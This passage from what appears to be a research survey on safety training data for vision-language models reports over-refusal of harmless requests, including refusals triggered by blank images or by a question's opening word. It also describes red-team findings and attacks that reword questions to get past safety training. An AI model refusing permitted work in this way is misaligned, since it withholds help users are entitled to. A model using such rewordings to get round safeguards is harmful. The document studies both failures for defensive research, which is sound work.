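The joint cases are also unevenly spread across types of harm. Hate accounts for 62% of them, with disability and religion the largest groups, while sexual content and exposure of people's faces have only seven cases each. The total of 1,261 is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has seen enough joint cases of any particular harm.

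HoliSafe departs from VLGuard's simple rule in only one way: its joint cases teach a model that a safe image and safe text can be unsafe together. However, the instructions to GPT-4o require a refusal whenever the image is unsafe, whatever the question. HoliSafe therefore contains no acceptable questions about harmful images, so a model trained on it has no reason to learn that such questions exist.

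### Red teams and outside workers

Red teamers, who deliberately look for failures, supplied another part of GPT-4V's refusal data. They can find failures that a generating model would miss. Their examples taught the model not to draw conclusions about a person that a photo can't support. In one example, the user uploads a photo of someone and asks for that person's personality type, and the target answer is a short refusal. People reviewed each example again before adding it to the training data.

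After this training, GPT-4V refused 100% of such requests in OpenAI's internal tests. Refusing them is probably easier than refusing requests for illicit advice. The photo and the question are both innocuous, but the question follows a recognisable pattern, so a model can learn to refuse it for almost any photo of a person.

The red teamers' findings on hateful content show more clearly what human testers add. GPT-4V usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but it did not always refuse when the user gave a less familiar name or a symbol. It sometimes wrote songs or poems praising hate figures if the user supplied their picture without naming them. It also recognized the historical meaning of the Templar cross but not its modern use by hate groups. Converting old text prompts would find such cases only if the prompts already mentioned the right groups and symbols.

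OpenAI said it added refusals for some of these cases but not all. Red-team data depends on what the testers happen to try, and the card doesn't give the number of examples they contributed. Because experts are expensive, red-teaming is better for finding a new kind of failure than for producing thousands of variations on it.

Prompts from early users give a more realistic picture of how people combine images and text. Over a thousand developers tried GPT-4V for three months, and OpenAI analysed part of the traffic from July and August 2023. About 20% of the sampled prompts asked for a general explanation or description of an image. OpenAI used the findings to improve its tests, models and safeguards, but the card doesn't say that OpenAI trained on the prompts themselves.

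Such users can also show when a planned refusal would do harm. Blind and low-vision people who tested GPT-4V through the app Be My Eyes repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including those of friends and family. A red teamer might reasonably flag these requests as a privacy risk, but the answers give these users information that sighted people get by looking.

Outside workers have also checked and labelled safety data. Crowdworkers annotated almost 100,000 question-answer pairs for the text-only *BeaverTails*, an average of 3.34 times each. Third-party reviewers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless image-text prompts that tend to make models refuse. Neither group wrote harmful image-text pairs. Writing them requires more skill than checking harmless pairs and exposes people to more unpleasant material.

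### How rare joint cases are

In *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) first searched SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V for benchmark cases in which the harm depends on the text and image together. They used one model to check each text for toxicity and another to check each image for violence, pornography or illegal acts. Only 40 of roughly 80,000 SPA-VL examples had both a benign text and a benign image.

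The count of 40 is surprisingly low, though. SPA-VL's own classifier rated only about half of its questions as unsafe, and Ji and colleagues say its images mainly show safe scenes. If half the texts and half the images were safe, independently of each other, about 20,000 of the 80,000 pairs would pass both checks. Either the new checks were much stricter, or the count also excludes pairs that are harmless in combination. In both cases, the search yielded very few usable joint cases, but 40 shouldn't be read as a precise count of the pairs that look harmless.

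To get more mixed-modal examples, Liu and colleagues took examples with a harmless image and toxic text and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the text so that the harm depended on the image. They kept a pair only if the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave an unsafe or questionable answer. This finds difficult cases quickly, but it selects for one model's weaknesses, so a training set built this way would leave out cases that Qwen2.5-VL-7B handles well and other models don't.

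They also created examples of everyday dangers that seldom appear in web data, such as mixing household chemicals or doing something risky on a slippery floor. Gemini wrote a description of a harmless-looking scene, a question from a naive user and an explanation of the danger, then drew the scene. The finished safety section has 591 examples based on existing data and 496 synthetic ones.

Liu and colleagues point out that automating this work is circular, because checking a joint case requires a model that understands how the image and text relate, which is the ability the benchmark tests. The consequences could be worse for training data. If the model writing the answers overlooks a danger, it will write a helpful answer, and the developer will train another model to make the same mistake.

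Human review avoids the circularity, but it is slow. In SIUO, 2,000 pictures yielded 102 accepted machine-written cases, or about one for every 20 pictures. At that rate, 10,000 joint cases would take around 200,000 pictures. Better models would presumably raise the yield, but people would still have to check the results.

### Size, realism and cost

The table compares the training sets.

| Dataset | Training examples | Pictures | Source of the text | Joint cases |
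|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V conversion | Unpublished | Web | Existing text prompts | Intended, number unpublished |
| VLGuard | About 3,000 | Research collections | GPT-4V | None intended |
| MIS | About 4,000 | Image generator | Qwen2.5-72B | None, 510 in the test set |
| HoliSafe | 10,215 | Earlier datasets and image generators | GPT-4o | 1,261 |
| BeaverTails-V | About 30,000 | Web search | Ovis1.6-Gemma2-9B | Very few |
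| SPA-VL | 93,258 | Web collection | Gemini 1.0 | Very few |

Dataset size is a poor guide to how well joint cases are covered. SPA-VL has about nine times as many training examples as HoliSafe but probably far fewer joint cases. A developer who wants a model to recognise openly harmful questions about many subjects might still prefer SPA-VL, since it divides harm into 53 types, compared with VLGuard's nine.

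These datasets are also less independent than they look in the table. About 43% of HoliSafe's images come from SPA-VL and another 6% from VLGuard. MIS takes some of its harmful elements from SPA-VL, and CSR-Bench rewrites examples from SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V. Choices made for one dataset, such as dropping images with more than five words, can therefore affect several others. A model trained on one dataset may do well on another partly because the two share material.

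Most of the pictures are real photographs or memes, but models wrote almost all the text. Real users make spelling mistakes, leave out context and send badly framed photos, but a language model asked for a harmful question tends to write a neat one. Generated pictures show the intended object more clearly than web photos do, but they can lack the clutter that makes a danger easy to miss.

MIS provides a small check on whether generated pictures are a fair substitute for real photographs. Ding and colleagues paired 100 of their test questions with real photographs. Before safety training, attacks on InternVL2.5-8B succeeded 76.0% of the time with real photographs, compared with 80.1% on the easy generated cases and 84.5% on the hard ones. With only 100 real cases, differences of this size could be due to chance, so generated pictures seem adequate, at least for this kind of prompt.

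None of these papers reports a cost per example that would allow a direct comparison, but the procedures require very different amounts of work. VLGuard used a single GPT-4V prompt to process each of its 2,000 training images. SPA-VL collected twelve answers to each of its 93,258 training prompts, about 1.1 million in total, and then used two GPT-4V judgements for each pair of answers compared. Most of that work is inexpensive computation. Joint cases need fewer model calls but much more human attention, because a reviewer has to imagine what could go wrong and whether the image and text together have an innocent reading.

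### Legal and human burden

Collecting harmful images raises problems that collecting harmful text mostly doesn't. A photograph may show a real victim or someone's identity card, and it may belong to someone who never agreed to its use. Some images, especially those of child sexual abuse, are illegal to possess in many countries whatever the purpose. Image collections also have different licences, or none. HoliSafe's developers found no licence information for the advertisements VLGuard used.

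They used generated images where real ones were too rare or raised legal issues over personal information. That protects real people's privacy, but a realistic picture of abuse can still distress reviewers, and someone could misuse it. Users of HoliSafe must register and agree not to use the dataset to generate or spread harmful content, and its developers keep download logs.

The people who filter these images see material that the finished dataset may not contain. SPA-VL's reviewers looked through images to remove explicit content, and BeaverTails-V's search for severe images meant people had to judge more of them. HoliSafe's annotators could refuse any item. Its developers also offered counselling and regular debriefings, and limited the number of sensitive examples in each session.

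The pictures in joint cases are harmless by design, so they are easier on reviewers. Liu and colleagues say their inputs contain no graphic violence or pornography. They still warned their annotators that some examples could be disturbing when taken as a whole, and let them skip items or withdraw at any time.

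## Training on mixed-modal examples and what it gains

A developer with mixed-modal refusal data still has to decide when to add it to training, how much ordinary data to mix in, and what answer the model should imitate. The published gains are often large, with attack success falling from around 90% to almost nothing, but they tend to shrink when the test examples come from a different source than the training data.

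### What the loss rewards

The loss for supervised fine-tuning stays the same as for text, except that the model also receives an image. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AM3Safety*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(y_i \mid v_i, x_i).$$

Here $v_i$ is the image, $x_i$ the text, $y_i$ the target answer and $N$ the number of examples. Training still makes the target answers more probable, but their probability now depends on the image as well as the text. The model can therefore learn to help with a question about one picture and refuse the same question about another. But if refusing every question about a knife fits the examples equally well, the model may learn to do that instead.

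Ordinary examples go into the same average. If a share $s$ of the examples is safety data, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + (1-s)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

A small $s$ can still have a large effect. A model that rarely refuses gives the target refusals a very low probability, so their loss starts high and produces large gradients.

### During or after visual training

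Zong and colleagues tried adding VLGuard at two stages. In mixed fine-tuning, they added it to the original visual training data, where it made up 0.3% of the examples for LLaVA and 0.1% for another model, MiniGPT-v2. In post-hoc fine-tuning, they trained the finished model further on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples. The runs are old but remain a useful baseline. The first three columns of results are attack success rates in percent, and the last is the percentage of harmless XSTest questions the model answered.

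| Model | VLGuard added | Typographic prompts | Harmless picture, harmful text | Harmful picture | Harmless typed questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Never | 90.4 | 87.5 | 72.6 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | After | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 80.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | During | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 82.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Never | 93.6 | 88.2 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | After | 2.0 | 5.2 | 12.4 | 81.2 |
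| MiniGPT-v2 | During | 0.0 | 6.3 | 10.2 | 84.0 |

The timing made little difference. Post-hoc training is more convenient. It took less than an hour on two GPUs for LLaVA-1.5-7B and doesn't require the original training data. Ding and colleagues had to use it for Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5, whose training data they couldn't access.

Zong and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data from 100 to 2,000 examples while keeping the ordinary data fixed. A small number was enough to make the model refuse plain harmful requests, and larger amounts mainly helped against a text attack that specifies how the model should begin its answer. The results they describe are for typed prompts, so we can't use them to determine how many examples a model needs to handle harmful pictures.

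In another test, the researchers trained on 500 images, none of them related to privacy. Attack success on harmful privacy images still fell to zero. This is encouraging, because no dataset can cover every harm, but the test had only 69 such images. GPT-4V also wrote the training and test questions from the same instructions, and every harmful training image came with a refusal, so a model that had learned to refuse questions about anything that looked like a harmful VLGuard image would have passed.

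The main VLGuard results have the same weakness, except those on FigStep, a separate benchmark of typographic prompts. However, all 500 FigStep prompts pair the same typed sentence with a similar-looking image, so a model could refuse them all by recognising the format.

*HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a more demanding test. On its benchmark, a LLaVA-1.5-7B model trained on VLGuard complied with 63.7% of neutral requests about harmful pictures, compared with 70.9% for the original model. On VLGuard's own harmful pictures, training had reduced attack success to 0.2%. The wording of the requests may explain much of the difference between the two benchmarks, because the unsafe text in VLGuard's pairs gives a model little practice at finding harm that only the picture shows.

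### How much ordinary data to add

Ordinary examples keep a model from learning to refuse too often. Zong and colleagues compared post-hoc training with and without them. The table shows the percentage of XSTest questions the model answered and its average score on two ordinary image-based tests.

| Training data | Harmless questions answered | Harmful questions answered | Ordinary image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
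| None added | 91.2 | 26.5 | 61.4 |
| VLGuard alone | 41.6 | 0.0 | 61.6 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 LLaVA examples | 80.8 | 6.0 | 62.8 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 text-only examples | 81.1 | 8.5 | 61.5 |

With VLGuard alone, the model refused more than half of the harmless questions. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples recovered about four fifths of the lost answers, at the cost of answering 12 of the 200 harmful questions. (The paper says these runs used LoRA, but the 80.8% matches its result for full fine-tuning. Its LoRA result was 77.2%, which leads to the same conclusion.)

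Scores on the ordinary image tests hardly changed, so they didn't reveal the refusals. VLGuard already includes about a thousand harmless questions about pictures, but these weren't enough to prevent them. The text-only examples worked as well as LLaVA's on XSTest, but XSTest is also text-only, so the type of ordinary data might matter more for harmless questions about pictures.

Lee and colleagues found a less favourable trade-off when they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on HoliSafe. Adding 10,000 ordinary examples to the training data lowered the over-refusal rate from 1.0% to 0.3% but raised the average attack success rate on their benchmark from 10.4% to 15.4%. They chose this mixture as the best compromise.

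I hesitate to conclude from this that HoliSafe needs no ordinary data, because its harmless test questions closely resemble those in its training set and none involves a harmful picture. The ordinary examples might prevent many more refusals on boundary-safe prompts.

### What the model should answer

Suppose a user sends a photograph of Priya's lunch box and asks for a label saying "Tom" to cover the name on it. A fixed refusal would be "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." A warning with a safe alternative would point out that the box seems to be Priya's and offer a label for Tom's own lunch. A reasoned answer would describe the photograph, including Priya's name, explain that the new label would hide it, and then decline.

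The order matters because the model writes one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer breaks down into

$$\log P_\theta(y \mid v, x) = \sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the next token and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has already written. If refusals always begin with "I'm sorry", the model has to choose between refusing and helping at the first word. If it describes the picture first, that choice can also draw on the description.

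Ding and colleagues tested this by keeping VLGuard's pictures and questions but replacing its answers to the 2,000 unsafe prompts. A larger model wrote new answers that first analysed why the prompt was unsafe and then responded safely. Most of the original answers, which Ding and colleagues call simple rejections, also give a reason after the apology, often in 50 to 90 words. The experiment therefore mostly compares answers that refuse and then explain with answers that reason first.

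The safety test was MSSBench, which pairs each harmless question with two pictures. One picture makes the question safe to answer, and the other makes it dangerous. A model that ignored the pictures would respond the same way both times and be right once, so its average accuracy would be 50%. The table gives MSSBench accuracy in percent, along with scores on MMT-Bench, an ordinary test whose questions here involve several images.

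| Model | Target answers | Safe situation | Dangerous situation | Average of the two | MMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | No training | 99.2 | 5.0 | 52.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Original refusals | 64.4 | 62.1 | 63.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Reasoned | 91.2 | 23.0 | 57.1 | 61.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | No training | 99.7 | 3.0 | 51.3 | 60.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Original refusals | 63.3 | 60.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
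| InternVL2.5-8B | Reasoned | 88.3 | 35.4 | 61.9 | 59.7 |

Reasoned answers clearly preserved more of Qwen2-VL's ordinary ability. They also led to far fewer mistakes in safe situations, but the models missed more of the dangerous ones. On average, they were no better than the original refusals at telling the two situations apart, and on Qwen2-VL they were worse. (Ding and colleagues took the Qwen2-VL version with original refusals from another team, so differences in training may have contributed.)

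Ding and colleagues argue that models trained on the original refusals refuse most images rather than recognising the danger. When the researchers paired harmless questions with a blank white image, Qwen2-VL refused 42% of them and InternVL2.5 refused 49%. This is strong evidence of excessive caution, but an average above 60% on MSSBench means that the images still sometimes influenced the answers in the right direction.

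The experiment did not test warnings and safe alternatives, so the evidence for those is less direct. Zhu and colleagues used something similar for health and financial questions, with target answers that refer the user to a qualified professional. After their full training, attack success on Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 41.9% to 20.4% for financial advice and from 19.3% to 9.2% for health. It also fell from 30.0% to 13.1% for legal advice, which had no dedicated examples of this kind. The training also included reinforcement learning, so the warnings may not have caused these drops.

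A related method rewards the model's reasoning instead of giving it an answer to copy. In *SafeGRPO* (2025), the model labels the image, the text and their combination before it responds. These labels correspond to $\ell(m,\varnothing)$, $\ell(\varnothing,q)$ and $\ell(m,q)$ in the notation for text leakage. Fixed rules reward the model for following the required format, matching the labels in a set of 3,000 image-text pairs, and behaving appropriately. The training therefore directly rewards the model for recognizing when two harmless parts are harmful together.

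### Reasoning about several images

Ding and colleagues' Multi-Image Safety (MIS) study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses reasoned answers to train models on prompts with two pictures. The training data combined the MIS training set with 500 ordinary examples.

After training, attack success on InternVL2.5-8B fell from 80.1% to 0.2% on the easy test cases and from 84.5% to 0.2% on the hard ones, which are joint cases. On the 100 cases with real photographs, it fell from 76% to zero. Almost all the safe responses contained reasoning rather than a short refusal. Asking Qwen2-VL-7B to think step by step without this training slightly increased attack success on the hard cases, from 89.4% to 95.5%.

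Only the training texts still show dangerous intent, so the model can't pass the test by looking for the same harmful words. But the same process produced both the training and test sets, and the test includes no harmless requests, so a model that gave a warning whenever it saw two generated pictures and a question connecting them would get a perfect score.

SIUO's human-written joint cases are a better check because another team built them and each prompt has only one picture. The table compares MIS with VLGuard when both have reasoned answers. The MIS columns show attack success (lower is better), and the SIUO columns show safe answers (higher is better).

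| Model | MIS hard, trained on VLGuard | MIS hard, trained on MIS | SIUO, trained on VLGuard | SIUO, trained on MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 22.2 | 1.8 | 40.5 | 50.0 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 27.3 | 1.6 | 49.7 | 38.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 15.9 | 0.8 | 44.9 | 46.1 |

Models trained on MIS did 15 to 26 points better on the MIS test than models trained on the other dataset. On SIUO, MIS training worked better for InternVL2.5-8B, worse for another model and about equally well for a third. InternVL2.5-8B scored 71.3% with MIS and 64.2% with the other dataset, a difference of about 12 of the 167 cases. It scored 24.9% before either training, so both datasets do help with unfamiliar cases that combine images and text. The evidence that two-picture examples help more than one-picture examples is weaker.

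Training on VLGuard examples with reasoned answers reduced the attack success rate against Qwen2-VL on the MIS test's two-picture joint cases from 89.4% to 22.2%, even though each training example contains only one picture. A developer may therefore not need separate training data for every number of images.

Ding and colleagues also removed all privacy and self-harm examples from the MIS training set and report that safety still improved in those categories, including on two outside benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than VLGuard's privacy test because the prompts in those benchmarks came from different sources.

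Safety training usually lowers a model's scores on general benchmarks, but training on MIS raised InternVL2.5-8B's average across five of them by 0.83 points, from 60.47% to 61.30%. Ding and colleagues credit the visual reasoning that the model learned from multi-image training, but their results suggest that most of the gain came from the 500 ordinary examples in the training data. Without those examples, the average rose by only 0.06 points, to 60.53%. Adding the same examples to VLGuard raised the average of the model trained on it by 1.63 points.

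About two thirds of the 0.83-point gain comes from MuirBench, a test of understanding several images together. The 500 ordinary examples come from a project that trained models on such tasks, so they probably produced most of the improvement. Still, a safety dataset that leaves general ability intact is useful, and the average scores of three other models also rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points.

Accuracy in MSSBench's safe situations fell from 99.7% to 87.7%. Ding and colleagues found that some of the errors were helpful answers with an added warning, which the benchmark counts as wrong. In one case, the user asked how to improve a tennis grip and sent a picture of a young child with a racket. The model gave tips but also mentioned protective gear.

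### Training an image classifier alongside the model

Lee and colleagues combined their dataset with an image classifier added to the model. After the language model processes the image tokens as usual, the system condenses them into a single list of numbers. A small two-layer network uses that list to assign the image to a category of harm or label it safe. Training reduces errors in the classifications and written answers together, so both influence the image encoder and the language model. The trained system can refuse a request and report which harm it detected in the image.

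The table shows attack success rates in percent on HoliSafe's benchmark, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. All four models started from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Training | Harmful text and image | Harmful text only | Harmful image only | Harmful only in combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 75.9 | 70.9 | 91.2 |
| VLGuard | 20.2 | 27.8 | 63.7 | 47.9 |
| SPA-VL | 19.1 | 18.6 | 68.8 | 55.4 |
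| HoliSafe and classifier | 0.1 | 0.7 | 22.3 | 12.1 |

Training on HoliSafe had by far the largest effect when the text was harmless. It is unclear how much the classifier contributed, because Lee and colleagues varied its size and number of layers but report no run without it. For joint cases, the correct image label is "safe", which alone gives the model no reason to refuse, so the improvement there probably comes mostly from the training answers.

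This benchmark favours HoliSafe because the training and test sets are two parts of one collection and GPT-4o wrote the questions in both. The HoliSafe model also led on outside benchmarks. It gave safe answers to 69.8% of VLSBench prompts, compared with 21.3% after training on VLGuard and 27.0% after SPA-VL. On SIUO, the figures were 60.5% for HoliSafe, 43.1% for VLGuard and 43.7% for SPA-VL.

The smaller lead on SIUO seems more informative to me than the larger one on VLSBench. VLSBench consists of questions about harmful pictures, and HoliSafe trains the model to refuse all such questions. A model that had learned this rule would do well on VLSBench even without understanding the question. SIUO's pictures are harmless, so the rule wouldn't help there. A perfect score on another outside test, HarmEval, means less, because it comes from SPA-VL, which also supplied many of HoliSafe's images.

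Lee and colleagues found that training had little effect on general ability, measured by the average score on four benchmarks. Across six models, the change in this average ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.3. Some individual benchmark scores fell more. Gemma3-27B's score on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, fell from 52.6% to 47.7%.

### Rewarding whole conversations

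The methods so far train on one request at a time. AM3Safety, published in January 2026, trains a model on whole conversations in which a harmful purpose emerges gradually. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on 500 single questions, 300 of which pair a general harmful request with a reasoned refusal, and then applies reinforcement learning to 7,000 conversations.

For each conversation, the model produces eight versions of its answers. A larger model, InternVL3-78B, scores every answer for safety and helpfulness. Training makes the versions with above-average total scores more likely and the others less likely. No person has to write a target answer or choose the better of two answers.

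Some turns count more than others. If $s_t$ and $h_t$ are the safety and helpfulness scores at turn $t$, the total reward is

$$r = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\beta h_t + s_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{U_t}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}},$$

$$U_t = \operatorname{Var}(s_t) + \lambda\max(0,\tau-\bar{s}_t).$$

The variance is high when some of the eight answers are safe and others aren't, which suggests that the model is unsure whether to refuse. The second part of $U_t$ adds weight when the average safety score $\bar{s}_t$ falls below a threshold $\tau$. Without it, a turn where all eight answers were equally unsafe would get no extra weight. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the importance of helpfulness and of this correction.

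Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a conversation has three turns. All eight answers are safe in each of the first two turns, and half are unsafe in the last. The last turn has a variance of 0.25, so even without the correction it gets somewhat more weight. Its weight is $e^{0.25}/(e^{0.25}+2)$, or about 39%, compared with 30% for each of the others.

The main test was Zhu, Dai and colleagues' *SafeMT*, a benchmark of conversations generated from harmful questions with images. On its eight-turn conversations, AM3Safety training cut the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 48.9% to 28.1%. Training on SPA-VL, whose examples have just one turn, reduced it almost as much, to 30.9%. The two trained models differed more in helpfulness, where a judge preferred the AM3Safety model's answers to the original model's in 63% of comparisons, but the SPA-VL model's in only 33%. Training on conversations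 seems to have helped mostly by making safe answers more useful.

Without the refusal examples at the start, reinforcement learning brought only modest improvements, and the model often answered harmful questions even when it had recognised the intent. If all eight answers comply, there is no refusal to reward, which may be why the model needed to learn to refuse first.

SafeMT is a partly independent test of AM3Safety. The two projects share a first author, and both used models to turn harmful image-text questions into conversations. But the training conversations average four turns, so the eight-turn test checks whether safety holds in conversations longer than the typical training example. The results on JailbreakV, where attack success fell from 44.3% to 11.9%, are less independent because some of the training conversations came from that benchmark's training portion.

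When scores are added up over a conversation, several good answers can make up for a dangerous one. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) addresses this possible weakness by also including the worst turn so far in its reward. If seven answers score 1 and one scores 0, the average is 0.875 but the minimum is 0. The project built 12,934 conversations for supervised training, 2,000 for reinforcement learning and 3,227 for testing, with each set averaging between six and just over seven turns. Its own benchmark is therefore similar to its training data in both length and origin.

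## Over-refusal and shortcuts learned from refusal data

A model can fit every example in a refusal dataset without learning what makes a request harmful. Suppose that in a training set every request for help stealing Priya's lunch begins with "Share", and no harmless request does. A model that refuses whenever a request begins with "Share" gets every example right. But it will also refuse someone who writes "Share a soup recipe Priya would like", and it may help someone who asks how to steal the lunch in different words.

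Researchers call this kind of link a spurious correlation, because the word predicts the label but has nothing to do with the harm. The link doesn't have to be perfect to help the model during training. VLGuard's training set contains 1,023 harmless pairs and 2,000 harmful ones, so a random pair is harmless 34% of the time. If a certain word began 80% of the harmless questions and 5% of the harmful ones, a question beginning with that word would be harmless with probability

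$$\frac{0.8\times 1{,}023}{0.8\times 1{,}023+0.05\times 2{,}000}\approx 0.89.$$

Using the word lowers the training loss, just as working out what the user wants does, and the word is much easier to use.

### Shortcuts in the wording

The 5% in that example is invented, but the 80% comes from VLGuard. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted the first words of VLGuard's questions and found that one common question word begins more than 80% of the harmless ones. Only harmful questions begin with "Share". GPT-4V wrote all of these questions from the same general instructions, which may explain the uniform phrasing.

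To test whether a trained model relied on the opening word, the researchers reworded harmful VLGuard questions to begin with the common word while keeping their meaning. They used a LLaVA-1.5-7B model whose visual training had included VLGuard. One rewording per question raised the attack success rate from 0.2% to 24.7%. When they tried three rewordings per question and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked, the rate was 55.0%. Rewordings without that opening word stayed ineffective, so paraphrasing alone doesn't explain the result. When the researchers blanked out the word, the probability of a refusal rose sharply.

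The reverse change made the model refuse harmless questions. The table gives results on VLGuard's test questions, in percent. The last two rows are for unlearning, the paper's proposed remedy.

| Training | Attack success, original wording | Attack success, three rewordings | Harmless refused, original wording | Harmless refused, beginning with "Share" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
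| VLGuard, during visual training | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| VLGuard, after visual training | 0.2 | 46.8 | 2.7 | 90.8 |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

The over-refusal result is clearer than the attack results. It took one rewording, which had no effect on the untrained model, whereas the attacks took three attempts, which also raised the untrained model's rate from 64.3% to 90.3%. Rewording undid much of the safety training, but the trained models were still a good deal safer than the untrained one.

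A second dataset, SPA-VL, supports the idea that the problem comes from the training data and not from the word itself. The same common word begins most SPA-VL questions, including many whose preferred answer is a refusal. A model trained on SPA-VL refused about 39% of harmless questions in their original wording and about 79% when they began with that word. Training on VLGuard had the opposite effect, with the word making refusals rarer.

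These results also show that measuring over-refusal on questions from the training source is misleading. The model with VLGuard in its visual training refused 4.5% of VLGuard's harmless questions but 68.7% of SPA-VL's, without any rewording. The model without VLGuard training refused 14.7% of the SPA-VL questions.

### Removing the refusal targets

Chen and colleagues removed the refusals from the training targets, which left no refusals for a word to become linked to. Rewriting the training questions so that each opening word is equally common among harmful and harmless ones would also have removed this shortcut, but it would have left any others that nobody had noticed.

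Their better-performing method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful material. It minimises

$$\ell_u(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x)-c\,v\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $x$ is a harmful question together with a harmful answer, $M_\theta(x)$ is the model's activations in certain middle layers, $v$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its size. Further terms keep the model's activations and answers on harmless data close to what they were. The other method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), trains the model away from its original behaviour on harmful questions.

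Both methods made the model much less sensitive to the opening word, although some sensitivity remained. The model also became slightly worse at ordinary tasks. With RMU, its accuracy on four sets of questions about images fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

However, the RMU model rarely refuses. When it received harmful questions in their original wording, 94.0% of its responses were irrelevant and 4.8% were refusals. A user who asks about something dangerous would get text on another subject, without a warning or a safer suggestion. NPO gave roughly equal shares of refusals and irrelevant responses.

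This also makes RMU's low over-refusal rate less reassuring. The rate counts only refusals, so it wouldn't include off-topic answers to harmless questions that look dangerous. The small drop in ordinary accuracy suggests that the model doesn't often go off topic on everyday questions. Boundary-safe prompts would be a harder test because they look more like the material the model has unlearned.

### Shortcuts in the picture

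An image can also affect refusals even when it adds no meaning. Ding and colleagues found that models trained on VLGuard's refusals often declined harmless questions that came with a blank white image. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this effect on a range of open models, using harmless and harmful requests from the text benchmark OR-Bench.

The study uses signal detection theory, which separates how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily it refuses in general. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. The standard measures are

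$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a normal distribution, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. A higher $d'$ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower $c$ means that it refuses more of everything. A model that goes from refusing 50% of harmful and 16% of harmless requests to refusing 84% and 50% has become stricter, but its $d'$ is still about 1.

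Adding a blank image clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 17 of 22 model settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. For a given model, any image shifted the threshold in the same direction, whether it was blank or a photograph, large or small. Text of the same length mostly had no such effect.

The shift doesn't seem to come from misreading the request. When the image came after the request, the model's internal states for the request's words didn't change, but its refusals still did. In one model, taking the internal change caused by the image and adding it to a text-only request made refusals more common, and removing that change made them less common.

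The blank-image study can't show what caused these shifts, and refusal data is only one possibility. But the shifts make many of the experiments described earlier harder to interpret. If a model answers more harmful requests when they come with pictures, some of the increase may be due to the presence of an image rather than its content. Testing the same requests with a blank image would be an easy way to control for this.

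Words inside a picture can also lead a model to refuse a harmless request. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of over-refusal and robustness, includes a request to describe an image that contains a written instruction. GPT-4.1 and several other models refused, apparently because they took the instruction as the user's request. Training a model to refuse typographic prompts could lead it to confuse describing text with obeying it if the data contain no harmless requests about images with alarming text.

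Teaching models to refuse less also has risks. In another case from the benchmark, the image contained a request for prohibited sexual content. Most models refused, but GPT-5 answered directly.

### Refusals in the model's own words

The shortcuts described so far come from the prompts in the training data, but the target answers can also make a model too cautious, especially if another model wrote them. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate those answers, so it picks up the other model's threshold for refusing. Yousaf and colleagues suspect that this causes much of the over-refusal in models that write out their reasoning.

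They propose self-guided safety alignment, in which the model being trained writes its own target answers. For each harmful training prompt, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model receives the prompt with a short warning that it is harmful, and writes a first draft of its reasoning, $w_0$.
2. It receives the prompt, the draft and an instruction to give more weight to safety. It rewrites the reasoning as $w$, which explains the possible harm and concludes that it should decline.
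3. Under a separate instruction, it writes the final answer $y$ based on the new reasoning. The answer declines, explains the concern using details from the picture, and offers a safe alternative.
4. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then uses the prompt, $w$ and $y$, without the instructions, so the model learns to respond this way unprompted.

In symbols, the second and third steps draw the target from

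$$q(w,y\mid x)=p_0(w\mid x,w_0,g_1)\;p_0(y\mid x,w,g_2),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $p_0$ is the model before training, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the instructions for the reasoning and the answer. For harmless training prompts, the model simply answers as it normally would, and those answers become the targets.

The comparison on LLaVA-CoT includes two methods that use reasoning written by other models, Think-in-Safety and MSR-Align. Think-in-Safety and the self-guided method start from the same 4,055 training prompts. All figures are percentages.

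| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal, MMSafetyAware | Over-refusal, MOSSBench | Average over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
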